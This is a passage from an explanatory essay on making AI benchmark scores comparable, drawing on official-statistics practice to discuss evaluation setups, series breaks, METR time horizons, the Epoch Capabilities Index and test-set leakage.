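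That guarantee fails if something pushes scores upward. If A's score is 5 points too low and B's is 5 points too high, the gap is wrong by 10 points, more than the error in either score. Contamination can cause this when it inflates one laboratory's scores more than another's. Choosing the best of many configurations on the same items used for the final score can cause it too.

### A common setup or the best setup for each model

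Evaluators use both approaches. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 came close to using a common setup, while Epoch AI uses each model's highest score across settings when it combines benchmarks. A common setup keeps differences in testers' effort out of the comparison, but the highest score gives a better idea of what a model can do.

Official statistics offer some support for the common setup. According to the Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences, when one producer makes both figures with the same survey, comparability is usually a question of precision. Comparison gets harder when the figures come from two surveys in one agency, and harder still when they come from offices in different countries. By this reasoning, one outside evaluator who tests every model should produce better comparisons than a table compiled from several developers' announcements. A fixed setup is also relatively easy for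 others to rerun.

Those who must adopt a common method lose some freedom to choose their own. More than 60% of Norway's official statistics fall under European law, which prescribes what the statistical office produces and, to some extent, how. *Beyond code of practice* presents this as a possible balance between real independence and comparability between countries, though it describes international comparability as a necessity for most official statistics. AI laboratories would lose some of this freedom too, and they might object that the standard setup was built around a competitor's model.

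MiniMax's 23-point difference between interfaces on tau-bench suggests that this objection can be serious. If the company's own interface gave the higher score and other models lost nothing on the standard one, a comparison through the standard interface would be wrong by 23 points, a much larger error than the one from the harness that suits only A.

Even an equal budget can mean equal tokens, equal cost or equal time. Suppose model A costs $2 per million tokens and model B costs $10. A limit of 500,000 tokens per task costs up to $1 for A and $5 for B, while a limit of $1 per task gives A 500,000 tokens and B only 100,000. A time limit would favour whichever model runs faster. Token limits also disadvantage models that reason at length, such as the larger version of gpt-oss. An evaluator has to choose which of these to make equal and report that choice.

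A fixed setup can also become less suitable over time. Suppose three successive models can solve 60%, 70% and 80% of the tasks, but all are tested with the same scaffold, which lacks tools that the newer ones use well. If the biases are −5, −10 and −15 points, the scores are 55%, 60% and 65%. A forecaster would see progress of 5 points per model when the true figure is 10.

Testing each model in its best setup stays close to the regulator's question and doesn't penalise a model for unfamiliar software. The main weakness is that effort is hard to equalise. A developer may spend months learning how to prompt its own model and an afternoon on a rival's. Even if each developer tests only its own model, the gap between the scores still depends on how well each developer ran its test, as with B's laboratory in the table.

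Searching for the best configuration also costs money and can bias scores upward. At $2 an attempt, roughly what Hugging Face reported for one leaderboard of agents, a single run of nine models on 500 tasks costs about $9,000. Trying ten configurations of each model costs about $90,000. If the ten are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, picking the highest score adds about 3 points. A laboratory that tried only one configuration would not get this bonus. Choosing the configuration on one set of items and reporting the score on another removes the bias but requires more items.

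One compromise is to standardise the search for a setup instead of the setup itself. The evaluator could give every model the same number of configurations, hours of expert attention and budget, then use whichever configuration did best on a separate set of items. This could still favour models that are easy to tune, or those whose quirks the expert already knows. However, being easy to tune is a real advantage for a buyer with limited time.

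### How much the choice moves a comparison

Much of the published evidence concerns how much a scaffold or budget changes one model's score. A reader comparing models also needs to know the interaction between model and setup, meaning how much more a change of setup affects some models than others. This interaction distorts the comparison, whereas an effect common to all models cancels out of the gap between their scores.

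For example, switching from the shared harness in the table that suits neither model to the one that suits only A raises A's score by 8 points and lowers B's by 3. The average score rises by 2.5 points, but the gap between the models grows by 11. If the switch had raised both scores by 8, the average would have risen much more, but the gap would have stayed the same.

On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold shifts scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If these are percentage points and both come from switching between the same two scaffolds, the switch changes the gap between the models by 4 points if both do better with the same scaffold, and by 26 points if they do better with different ones. Which case is closer to the truth can't be determined from these two maximums alone.

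The AutomationBench scores that Marie collected in September 2026 are more informative because they cover two models in two tables. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and by 3.6 in Meta's. Both models scored more than 20 points higher in Meta's table, but the gap between them changed by less than 4 points, so most of the difference between the tables affected both models alike.

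Mixing the tables would be far more misleading. Comparing Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol would put Opus 5 almost 20 points behind. Using Meta's score for Opus 5 and Anthropic's for GPT-5.6 Sol would put Opus 5 almost 31 points ahead.

This is some evidence that scores from one source can support a comparison even when their levels are in doubt. But it covers only two models and one benchmark, and Meta drew its comparison scores from several sources, so the two figures in its table may not come from the same setup. The near-agreement also disappears when the gap is expressed as a ratio. In Anthropic's table, Opus 5 solves 37% more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in Meta's, 8% more.

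An evaluator could test the comparison directly by running several models through several setups on the same items. With four models, four scaffolds and 100 tasks at $2 an attempt, trying each task once with every pairing of model and scaffold would cost about $3,200. The evaluator could then estimate the interaction between model and scaffold, which is how much the gap between two models typically depends on the scaffold. The estimate would be rough, because 100 tasks leave a lot of random error.

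### Publishing both scores

Since the two kinds of score answer different questions, an evaluator could publish both. Eurostat recommends something similar when users disagree about a definition, as they do with unemployment. For the two models above, the result would depend on which shared harness the evaluator had chosen:

| Shared harness | A: shared → own setup | B: shared → own setup | Gap, shared | Gap, own setups |
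|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits neither model | 70 → 79 (+9) | 65 → 69 (+4) | 5 | 10 |
| Suits only A | 78 → 79 (+1) | 62 → 69 (+7) | 16 | 10 |

The figures in brackets show how much each model gains from its own setup. The two gaps are similar only when these gains are similar. In both rows the gains differ, so the choice of setup affects the comparison, which a reader couldn't tell from either score alone.

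But readers can't treat the two measured gaps as limits on the true gap, because it doesn't always lie between them. With the harness that suits neither model, the measured gaps are 5 and 10 points, and the true gap of 6 falls between them. With the harness that suits only A, the measured gaps are 16 and 10, and the true gap lies outside that range.

In the first row, the shared harness held both models back almost equally, A by 10 points and B by 9. A gains 9 points from its own setup and B only 4 because A's laboratory did a better job of elicitation. Readers could mistake A's larger gain for evidence that the shared harness was unfair to A.

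An independent evaluator could help by tuning the setup for the model that looks weaker. If the evaluator did this for B and got 73%, readers could use the higher of the two results for each model. The scores would then be 79 and 73, and the gap would be correct. Taking the higher score is reasonable because weak elicitation can only lower a score, provided that chance or contamination hasn't inflated it. Likewise, if the shared harness gives a model a higher score than the developer's own setup, the developer has not found the best setup.

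Evaluators could also estimate how much performance they might have missed. If they judged that each laboratory was within 5 points of the best possible result, A's true value would lie between 79 and 84 and B's between 69 and 74. The true gap would then be between 5 and 15 points, before allowing for random error. This range is wide, but it contains the true gap of 6 and shows that the measured gap of 10 depends on an assumption about elicitation. The 5-point limit is hard to justify, because evaluators can't observe how well a model would perform with a setup that hasn't been tried.

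Publishing both scores has drawbacks too. It at least doubles the number of runs, and a developer can put the higher score in its headline. Developers also have little reason to publish the lower score, so an outside evaluator may have to supply the shared-setup result, and errors in either test could then add to the difference between the two scores. Even so, two labelled scores are more useful than one score with an unknown setup, particularly when users need different things from them.

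### When the conflict disappears

Many improvements help both the scores and the comparison. If a fault in the harness makes every model lose the same 5 points, fixing it raises all the scores and leaves the gaps between models unchanged. Adding items or runs for every model reduces random error in the scores and usually in the gaps.

Correcting answer keys also usually improves both the measurement and the comparison, because wrong keys lower the scores and shrink the gap between a stronger and a weaker model. In the earlier example, where 4% of the keys were wrong, correcting them would raise both scores and widen the gap from 28.8 points to the true 30.

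A correction can make a comparison worse when it is applied to only some of the scores. Epoch AI's rescaling of FrontierMath, for example, turns a raw 40% into about 70%. If a reader compares that 70% with another model's uncorrected 45%, the first model seems to be 25 points ahead, although the second would score about 79% after the same correction. Comparing the raw scores would at least have put the models in the right order. Rescoring every model solves the problem, as long as the evaluator still has the models' answers or can run the older models.

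A large enough gap between models makes the conflict harmless for some purposes. If two models truly differ by 30 points, a 4-point difference in bias won't change which one a buyer should prefer on performance, though it may affect whether the better model is worth a higher price. The conflict doesn't arise when a regulator checks a single model against a fixed limit. The evaluator can then use the best elicitation available, unless the limit is based on scores from an older setup.

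## Changing the method without losing the series

When an evaluator switches to a better scaffold, a limit a developer set under the old one becomes hard to interpret. Statistical offices have the same problem whenever they improve a survey that people use to follow a trend.

When there is a break in series, a statistical office can do a lot of work for its users or very little. At most, it runs the old and new methods side by side for a time, maintains both series, and recalculates the old figures as if the new method had always applied. With less work, it can measure the difference once and publish an adjustment factor, which users can apply to the old figures themselves. At the least, it describes the change, perhaps with a guess at the direction of its effect, and starts a new series.

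Finland switched from postal questionnaires to interviews in 1983, and Eurostat puts the effect at 100,000 extra employed people. A user who had only a description of the change would have known that part of the rise in employment since 1982 was artificial, but not how much. With Eurostat's figure, the user could have added 100,000 to the 1982 estimate and made a fair comparison. Adjusting earlier years is riskier. In a year when employment was 10% lower, the postal survey might have missed 100,000 people again, or 90,000 if it always missed the same share. An office that recalculates the whole series has to decide how much to add for each year.

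Offices can also phase in a change so that no single month shows a jump. In *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017) describe how Australia introduced computer-assisted interviewing in its labour force survey. From October 2003, a random 10% of interviewers used the new system. The share rose to 40% in February 2004, 70% in June and 100% in August. The gradual rollout limited the effect on the published figures and left time to react if something went wrong.

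Phasing in suits small changes, because it spreads a jump in scores over several versions without removing it. Suppose an evaluator replaces a tenth of a benchmark's items in each new version with harder ones, and replacing them all would lower scores by 8 points. Each version then lowers scores by 0.8 points, which is well within the random error of most tests. But a forecaster who compares the first version with the eleventh will underestimate progress by 8 points, and may never see a break in the series.

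### Sweden's recalculation

Wallgren and Wallgren's *Linking a system of time series* describes an unusually thorough recalculation. In January 1993, Statistics Sweden changed its labour force survey's definition of unemployment, its estimation method and the weeks it covered. Levels jumped and seasonal patterns shifted. The office needs about five years of monthly data before it can seasonally adjust a series, so it decided to recalculate every month from 1987 to 1992 rather than wait until 1998.

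The three changes needed different repairs. The new definition was the easiest to handle because the old questionnaire had already asked people about their search for work, so staff could reclassify each person from the stored answers.

For the new method of estimation, they compared both methods on the 1992 data. Better correction for non-response lowered employment by about 1% and raised unemployment by about 5%. They did not apply these corrections unchanged to every year, because non-response had grown from 11% to 14% over the period. They assumed that the error grew with it:

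correction in a month = correction in 1992 × (non-response in that month / 14%)

A 5% correction for 1992 therefore becomes about 3.9% for a month with 11% non-response.

The hardest part was adjusting for the weeks the old survey covered, which were one or two a month. The office had chosen those weeks to avoid public holidays, so the data contained nobody who was absent from work because of a holiday. Reweighting could not add such people, so Wallgren and Wallgren invented holiday absences for some of the respondents.

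Wallgren and Wallgren also had to keep the results consistent. The survey produces about 30,000 series a month, and if the office had adjusted each one separately, the employed, the unemployed and those outside the labour force would no longer have added up to the population. Instead, they linked only about a hundred key series and then recalculated each respondent's weight, the number of people the respondent stands for, to match them. If employment had to fall by 2% and the rest of the population had to rise by 8%, an employed person's weight would go from 350 to 343, and the weight of someone who was not employed would go from 360 to 389. Any table the office makes from the new weights then adds up automatically.

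An evaluator who adjusts a benchmark's overall score and its subject scores separately would run into the same inconsistency. Working from the results for each item avoids it.

The office had also overhauled the survey in 1987, and even the recalculated figures are not comparable with the corresponding series from before that year.

### Measuring the size of a break

While a survey's method stays the same, every figure contains about the same bias, so the bias doesn't show in the series. A new method changes the bias, and the series jumps even if the quantity being measured hasn't changed. Van den Brakel and colleagues call this jump a discontinuity. How a statistical office should estimate it depends on what changed in the method.

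If the change affects only how the data are processed, the office can process its existing data both ways. When Europe adopted a new classification of economic activities in 2008, offices could code the same businesses under both systems and compare the results. If the change affects how people answer, as a new questionnaire does, the existing answers can't show its effect, so the office needs a parallel run of the old and new methods.

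In the best kind of parallel run, the office divides one random sample between the old and new methods. The estimated discontinuity is the new result minus the old one. Because the variances of two independent samples add up, the smaller sample limits the precision.

In early 2005, Statistics Netherlands tested a replacement for a police survey by collecting about 5,500 responses with the new design and 52,500 with the old. Under simple random sampling, a yes/no question that everyone answers, with results near 50%, would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points in the new design and 0.2 in the old. The standard error of the discontinuity, the difference between the two results, would also be about 0.7 points, and enlarging the old design's sample would barely have reduced it.

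According to *Quality procedures for survey transitions*, the new design changed measured satisfaction with the police by about 10%. In response, the interior ministry, one of the main users, kept the old survey going in 2006. The experiment measured only the combined effect of changing the questionnaire, the target population and the way of contacting people, so it could not show how much each change contributed.

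A parallel run also protects the office if the new method fails. The Dutch travel survey ran two designs throughout 1998. For the first six months, the office assigned 13,000 addresses a month to the old design and 1,650 to the new one, then gradually reversed the proportions over the next six months. The new design raised the response rate from about 55% to more than 70%. If the new design had failed, the old one would still have supplied figures for most of the year.

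Parallel runs are expensive, and sometimes an office can't pay for one. Budget cuts in 2004 forced Statistics Netherlands to change its crime survey without any overlap. The estimated number of offences then rose sharply, at a time when the government had a strong policy to reduce crime. The office turned to a time-series model, which in a simple form is

*yₜ* = *Lₜ* + *Sₜ* + *δxₜ* + *eₜ*

Here *yₜ* is the published estimate for period *t*, *Lₜ* the underlying trend, *Sₜ* the seasonal pattern and *eₜ* random error. *xₜ* is 0 before the change of method and 1 afterwards, so *δ* is the discontinuity. Suppose a series with no seasonal pattern runs 30, 31, 32, 33 under the old method and 39, 40, 41 under the new one. Continuing the old trend gives 34 for the first new period, so the estimate of *δ* is 39 − 34 = 5.

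This works only if nothing else affected the figures at the moment of the change. A real fall in crime in 2005 would have hidden part of the break, so the model would have underestimated it. *Quality procedures for survey transitions* treats the method as second best and notes that it is slow, because the estimate becomes accurate only as figures from the new design accumulate. After 2005, Statistics Netherlands ran a small parallel survey each time it redesigned the crime survey.

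A time-series model is likely to work even worse for benchmarks. Crime usually changes gradually from year to year, but a new AI model can be much better than the last one. If an evaluator changes the scaffold and tests only new models with it, a jump in the scores could come from the new scaffold or from better models.

### Rerunning old models

Evaluators can often run a model from two years ago on this year's test, whereas a statistical office can't go back and interview the Swedes of 1987 with the questionnaire of 1993. This is a great advantage for evaluators, because they can include every old model that is still available in a parallel run.

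Some changes don't require new runs. If the evaluator has corrected answer keys or replaced the grader, it can mark the stored answers again, much as Sweden reclassified its old respondents. This costs little and works even for models that no longer exist, as long as someone kept the full answers and not just the marks. New items, prompts, scaffolds or budgets require new runs.

Models that anyone can download stay available as long as somebody keeps a copy. But if a company withdraws a model that only it hosts before an evaluator has run the new test on it, the evaluator has to estimate the missing score from models tested on both versions.

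Suppose three models took both versions of a test:

| Model | Old method | New method | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 55 | −7 |
| B | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| C | 78 | 77 | −1 |

A fourth model, which its developer has withdrawn, scored 50 under the old method. The mean shift is −4, so a single adjustment factor gives it a new score of 46. But the weaker the model, the more it lost. The straight line through the three pairs is

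new = 66 + 1.375 × (old − 70)

and for an old score of 50 it gives 38.5. The two methods differ by 7.5 points, almost twice the size of the mean shift itself.

The line fits the three pairs perfectly, which makes 38.5 look more certain than it is. If random error in the new scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3.7 points at an old score of 50, which is well outside the range of 62 to 78, compared with 1.2 points at an old score of 70. The 95% interval around 38.5 would run from about 31 to 46, nearly reaching the result from the single factor.

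The remedy is to rerun weak models as well as strong ones. Adding a weak model with an old score of 45 would cut the standard error at 50 from 3.7 points to about 1.5. Rerunning only the leading models, which interest people most, is not enough because the withdrawn models tend to be old and weak.

A straight line also can't be accurate over the whole scale. This one gives 0 for an old score of 22 and more than 100 for any old score above about 95. Fitting the line to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers, keeps the results between 0 and 100. It gives about 39 for an old score of 50, close to the straight line's result, but about 11 for an old score of 22. With only these three models, there is no way to tell which fit is right for scores that low.

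Both kinds of line depend on the assumption that the withdrawn model would have responded to the new method as the others did. The assumption would fail for an old model that struggles with a new scaffold's tools, and nobody could tell this from its old score.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known series in the field. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They measured the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. METR fits a curve for each model:

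log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*(log *h* − log *t*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In January 2026, METR (2026) changed both the tasks and the harness. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced its own harness, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

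METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. It left out the others because their developers had withdrawn them, they would have needed a very different scaffold, or they were far behind the best models of their day and unlikely to affect the trend. For two models that were about to become unavailable, it ran the new tasks on the old harness. At six runs per task, the number METR later used, testing 14 models on 228 tasks would take 19,152 attempts. If each attempt cost $2, the total would be about $38,000, but attempts at long tasks probably cost more than $2.

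The results moved in both directions. These are the estimates for seven of the models, in minutes:

| Model | Old series | New series | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

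As in the invented example, the weak models' horizons fell and the strong models' did not. The average change across the seven models, on a logarithmic scale, is only about −4%, so applying it to the withdrawn models would barely change their horizons. But the trend for models released since 2023 became steeper. The horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold.

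The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR calculated it from a mixed series in which GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 kept their old estimates. A line through the logarithms of the seven pairs would cut an old horizon of one minute to about 20 seconds, and lowering the earliest points this way would make the long trend steeper. That is a long extrapolation, and the earliest models could probably do only very short tasks, which the revision may hardly have changed. Still, the unchanged doubling time is weak evidence that the revision did not affect the long trend.

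METR also tested the harness separately, which the Dutch police survey could not do with its many simultaneous changes. For o3, the four combinations gave these horizons:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness (Vivaria) | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| New harness (Inspect) | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new harness, Inspect, shortens o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and lengthens it by 3 minutes on the new ones. All four horizon estimates behind these differences have wide intervals, so chance could explain much of the change. But a paired comparison on the old tasks found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly lower on Inspect, and METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. METR attributed most of the overall revision to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

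The percentages may overstate how much the measured ability of the GPT-4 models changed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. When a model's horizon is in that range, a small change in its success rate moves the horizon a long way. Both GPT-4 models had horizons in this range before and after the revision, so a fall of 57% could reflect quite a small change in measured ability.

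On 3 March 2026, METR made a second revision, this time to correct a mistake. Its software had included a penalty that favoured shallow curves, which could lengthen a strong model's horizon. If a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and *β* is 1, its horizon is 9 hours. If the penalty lowers *β* to 0.9 and the curve still passes through the same point, the horizon becomes about 11.5 hours. In a post later that month, METR (2026) reported that the correction had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. METR needed no new runs because it could refit the curves to the stored results for every model.

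A 20% correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the level. By then the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was passing most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, the estimate dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

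Growth rates may be less sensitive to error than levels, because an error that affects all models by the same proportion cancels when they are compared. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats the human completion times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the completion times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. But the check kept the same tasks, and changing the tasks in January had shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

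METR disclosed its revisions well by the standards of AI evaluation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that carries the series, offers both the old and new versions, links to the data and code, and has a dated list of changes that includes the March mistake. From May 2026, METR also warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

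METR responded to that limit in November 2026 with much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also included open-ended work, in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

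The open-ended tasks extend what METR measures, so their results belong in a separate series. The January revision shows that a forecaster would need results on the new tasks for several older models, including weak ones, before joining the 27-hour horizon to the earlier points. Without those results, part of a rise from 12 hours to 27 could come from the choice of tasks.

### FrontierMath's correction

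Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath was a different kind of revision because it repaired faults in existing items. Dividing the old scores by 0.57, the share of sound items in the main tiers, required no new runs. The number is in effect a published adjustment factor that any reader can apply.

The factor multiplies the raw score, so higher scores shift by more points. A raw 10% becomes about 18%, and a raw 57% becomes 100%. Adding the same number of points to every score would have been badly wrong for most models.

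The factor slightly overstates the score of a model that earned marks on the faulty items. If a model with a raw score of 40% had matched the wrong key on 5% of the faulty items, its true rate on the sound items would be about 66%, not the 70% the factor gives. An evaluator who knows which items are faulty can instead re-mark the stored answers on the sound items alone, but for a withdrawn model this is possible only if somebody kept the answers.

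Almost all of the rise in scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, is real progress on the problems rather than an effect of the break in the series. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier in September 2026, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Even if the original tier had contained as many faulty items as the main tiers did, rescaling would raise the 5% to only about 9%.

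Saturation also makes a series harder to continue, because linking a successor test to the old one requires models that took both and scored somewhere in the middle on each. If the leading models all score close to 100% on the old test, and the older ones close to 0% on the new test, evaluators can learn little from their scores about how the two scales correspond. They therefore need to link the new test before the old one saturates, or they may have to end the series. A series can also end because its test stops being trustworthy, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

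### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes linking much further. Epoch AI uses it to put many benchmarks on one scale, including tests that have saturated and tests that early models never took. Nguyen and Fithian describe it as a major alternative to the time horizon, and trace both to item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together, as the model that NIST recommends does. The index treats a whole benchmark much as that theory treats a single question:

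log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *a*(*C* − *D*)

Here *s* is a model's score on a benchmark, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. A statistical program finds the values of *C* for all models, and of *D* and *a* for all benchmarks, that best fit the scores.

An invented example with two benchmarks shows how the link works. Let *a* be 1 for both, and let the easy benchmark have a difficulty of 0.

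| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | Not tested | 1.0 |
| Middle | 95% | 27% | 2.9 |
| New | Not tested | 73% | 4.9 |

The old model scored 73% on the easy benchmark, and the new model scored 73% on the hard one. The middle model took both, so we can use its scores to compare the other two. Its 95% on the easy benchmark implies a capability of 2.9, and its 27% on the hard one then implies that the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 3.9. The new model's 73% on that benchmark therefore puts its capability at about 4.9.

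The comparison depends on the middle model's score of 95%. If its true score were 97%, and wrong answer keys accounted for the 2-point difference, the middle model's capability would be 3.5 and the new model's 5.5. Correcting this error near the top of the scale would widen the gap between the old and new models from 3.9 to 4.5. With many linking models and many benchmarks, such errors partly average out, unless they are all in the same direction.

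The scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so whoever builds such an index has to choose a zero point and a unit. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the index can combine many tests because it does not tie capability to anything outside those tests, so a point on it has no direct meaning, whereas a time horizon is measured in hours.

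The model also makes some strong assumptions:

- One number describes a model's capability. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at chemistry has no single correct place on the scale, and its estimate will depend on which tests it happened to take.
- A benchmark is equally difficult for everyone, at all times. This fails if later models have seen the items, or if evaluators use better scaffolds for newer models.
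- The missing scores are not missing for a reason that matters. If developers publish results mainly on tests where their models do well, the index will tend to rate those models too highly.

Epoch AI does not have to rerun old models each time a new benchmark appears, because its statistical model needs only some overlap in which AI models took which benchmarks. A withdrawn model stays on the scale because other models took at least one of the same benchmarks. Its estimated capability can still change, since all the values are calculated jointly. New results may change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and, with it, the estimated capability of every model that took that benchmark. METR usually fits a separate curve for each model, so adding a new one does not change the others.

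Correcting one benchmark can have little effect on such an index. If Epoch AI's rescaling of FrontierMath raises every model's score, the calculation can mostly account for this by lowering the benchmark's estimated difficulty, and the models' estimated capabilities hardly change. The estimate of *a* will change too, because the rescaling raises log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) by 1.3 for a raw score of 40% but by 0.8 for a raw score of 20%.

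To follow how the index itself has moved, a reader needs dated copies of earlier estimates as well as the source of each score. If a model stood at 140 in March and 143 in September without anyone testing it again, a reader could tell that the scale had shifted only by checking the March copy.

Some forecasters have also converted index scores into METR time horizons, using models that have both. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the results are far too high. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Most of that gap may not come from the conversion, because METR's tasks are tidier than everyday research, where a model may have a much shorter horizon. But the conversion has the same weakness as the line through three models. It is most useful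 for the newest models, which METR has not yet measured or cannot measure reliably, and their index scores lie beyond the range the forecasters used to fit it.

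## When test questions leak into training

An index like Epoch AI's relies on the assumption that a benchmark is equally hard for every model, which is false once some models have been trained on its questions. A model that has learned the answers can score well without being any better at the work the test represents, and readers can't tell from the score that this has happened.

### How test material reaches a model

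Benchmark authors usually put their items online so that others can run the test. Developers then collect these items when they gather training text from the web. They can search the text for known items and delete them, but as Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale*, exact matching misses paraphrases and translations.

Some benchmarks are built from material that was already public. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs that programmers had fixed in open-source software, so the fixes were online before the benchmark existed. A developer who deletes every copy of the benchmark from the training data may still leave the solutions in.

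A developer can also train a model on many tasks that resemble a test without using the test's own items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the items themselves enter training. Benchmaxxing is not strictly contamination, and the model may really improve at such tasks. But its score can rise much more than the wider ability that readers take the score to measure.

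Finally, an agent with web access can find the answers during the test. CAISI points out that this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model and so could not have leaked into its training.

### What leakage does to a score

Let *c* be the share of items that have leaked, *p* the model's success rate on unseen items and *m* its success rate on leaked ones. If the leaked items are otherwise as hard as the rest, then

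expected score = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cm*

Suppose 20% of a test has leaked into a model's training data, and the model solves 95% of the leaked items and 60% of the rest. Its expected score is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60%, or 67%. A second model that was trained on none of the items and solves 64% of them would rank lower, even though it is better at solving unseen items.

The usual confidence interval does not show whether leaked questions have inflated a score. If leakage raises a model's score on a 500-item test from a true 60% to 67%, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 71%, which excludes the true score.

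The bias is *c*(*m* − *p*), or 7 points in this example. A stronger model gains less from the same leak. If it solves 90% of unseen items and 95% of leaked ones, its score rises by 1 point. Leakage therefore tends to shrink the gaps between models when it affects them all equally, but it can reverse their order when it affects one more than another.

Realistic values for *c* are hard to find. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, nine from each of its 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained much of the question's wording together with the correct answer. If a model had learned all of those questions, and *p* and *m* were again 60% and 95%, its score would be about 5 points too high. But a question can be online without being in a particular model's training data.

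A test question can be in the training data without helping a model answer it. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found leaked shares of 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models generally did significantly better on the leaked questions in ARC and HellaSwag, but leakage hardly affected their results on MMLU. Even a large leaked share does little to distort a benchmark score if the leak barely changes how well models do on those questions.

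Singh measured the difference between *m* and *p* by deliberately leaking a test. The test had 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and nobody could work out the right one from the task itself. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half of the tasks and another copy on the answers to the other half, repeating each training record 32 times. For every task, one copy had seen the answer and the other had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not explain the result.

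The model copies that had not seen the answer scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Seeing it added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. One model gained more in Python and the other more in SQL, a database language, so no single correction would suit both. If 20% of a test's questions had leaked, gains of this size would raise the score by only 0.6 to 2.1 points. However, Singh applied the extra training at 28% to 44% of its full strength, so the gains depend partly on that choice. Singh also cites an experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues in which the effect depended on how many times a test appeared in the training data.

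### What the quality framework leaves out

Statistical offices can publish their questionnaires without much risk, because reading the labour force survey in advance does not change whether anyone in a household has a job. The framework therefore does not need to cover whether publishing a measuring instrument changes what it measures.

Benchmarking AI often changes what is being measured. *Design*, a chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement, explains that ordinary statistical methods treat the thing measured as fixed. This assumption fails when a developer's reputation, funding or regulatory standing depends on a score. The chapter's example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose. Ratings jumped after the first edition because companies had learned which disclosures counted. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato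 and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical publications, similarly describes benchmarks as helping to shape AI because they influence how developers train their models.

This undermines the framework's test for comparability. Eurostat compares the concepts and methods used to take each measurement. In the example above, the models that scored 67% and 64% could have answered the same items through the same harness, with the same prompt, budget and grader. A count of design differences would be zero, but the scores would not be comparable because the models had seen different material before the test.

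Leakage also makes openness riskier for benchmarks than for official statistics. Eurostat considers that making statistics more accessible rarely has any drawback except the expense, but any benchmark item that an evaluator publishes for others to check may become training material. Accessibility then conflicts with accuracy and comparability. Evaluators can avoid this risk by publishing which numbered items each model got right without publishing the items themselves, which is enough for a paired comparison.

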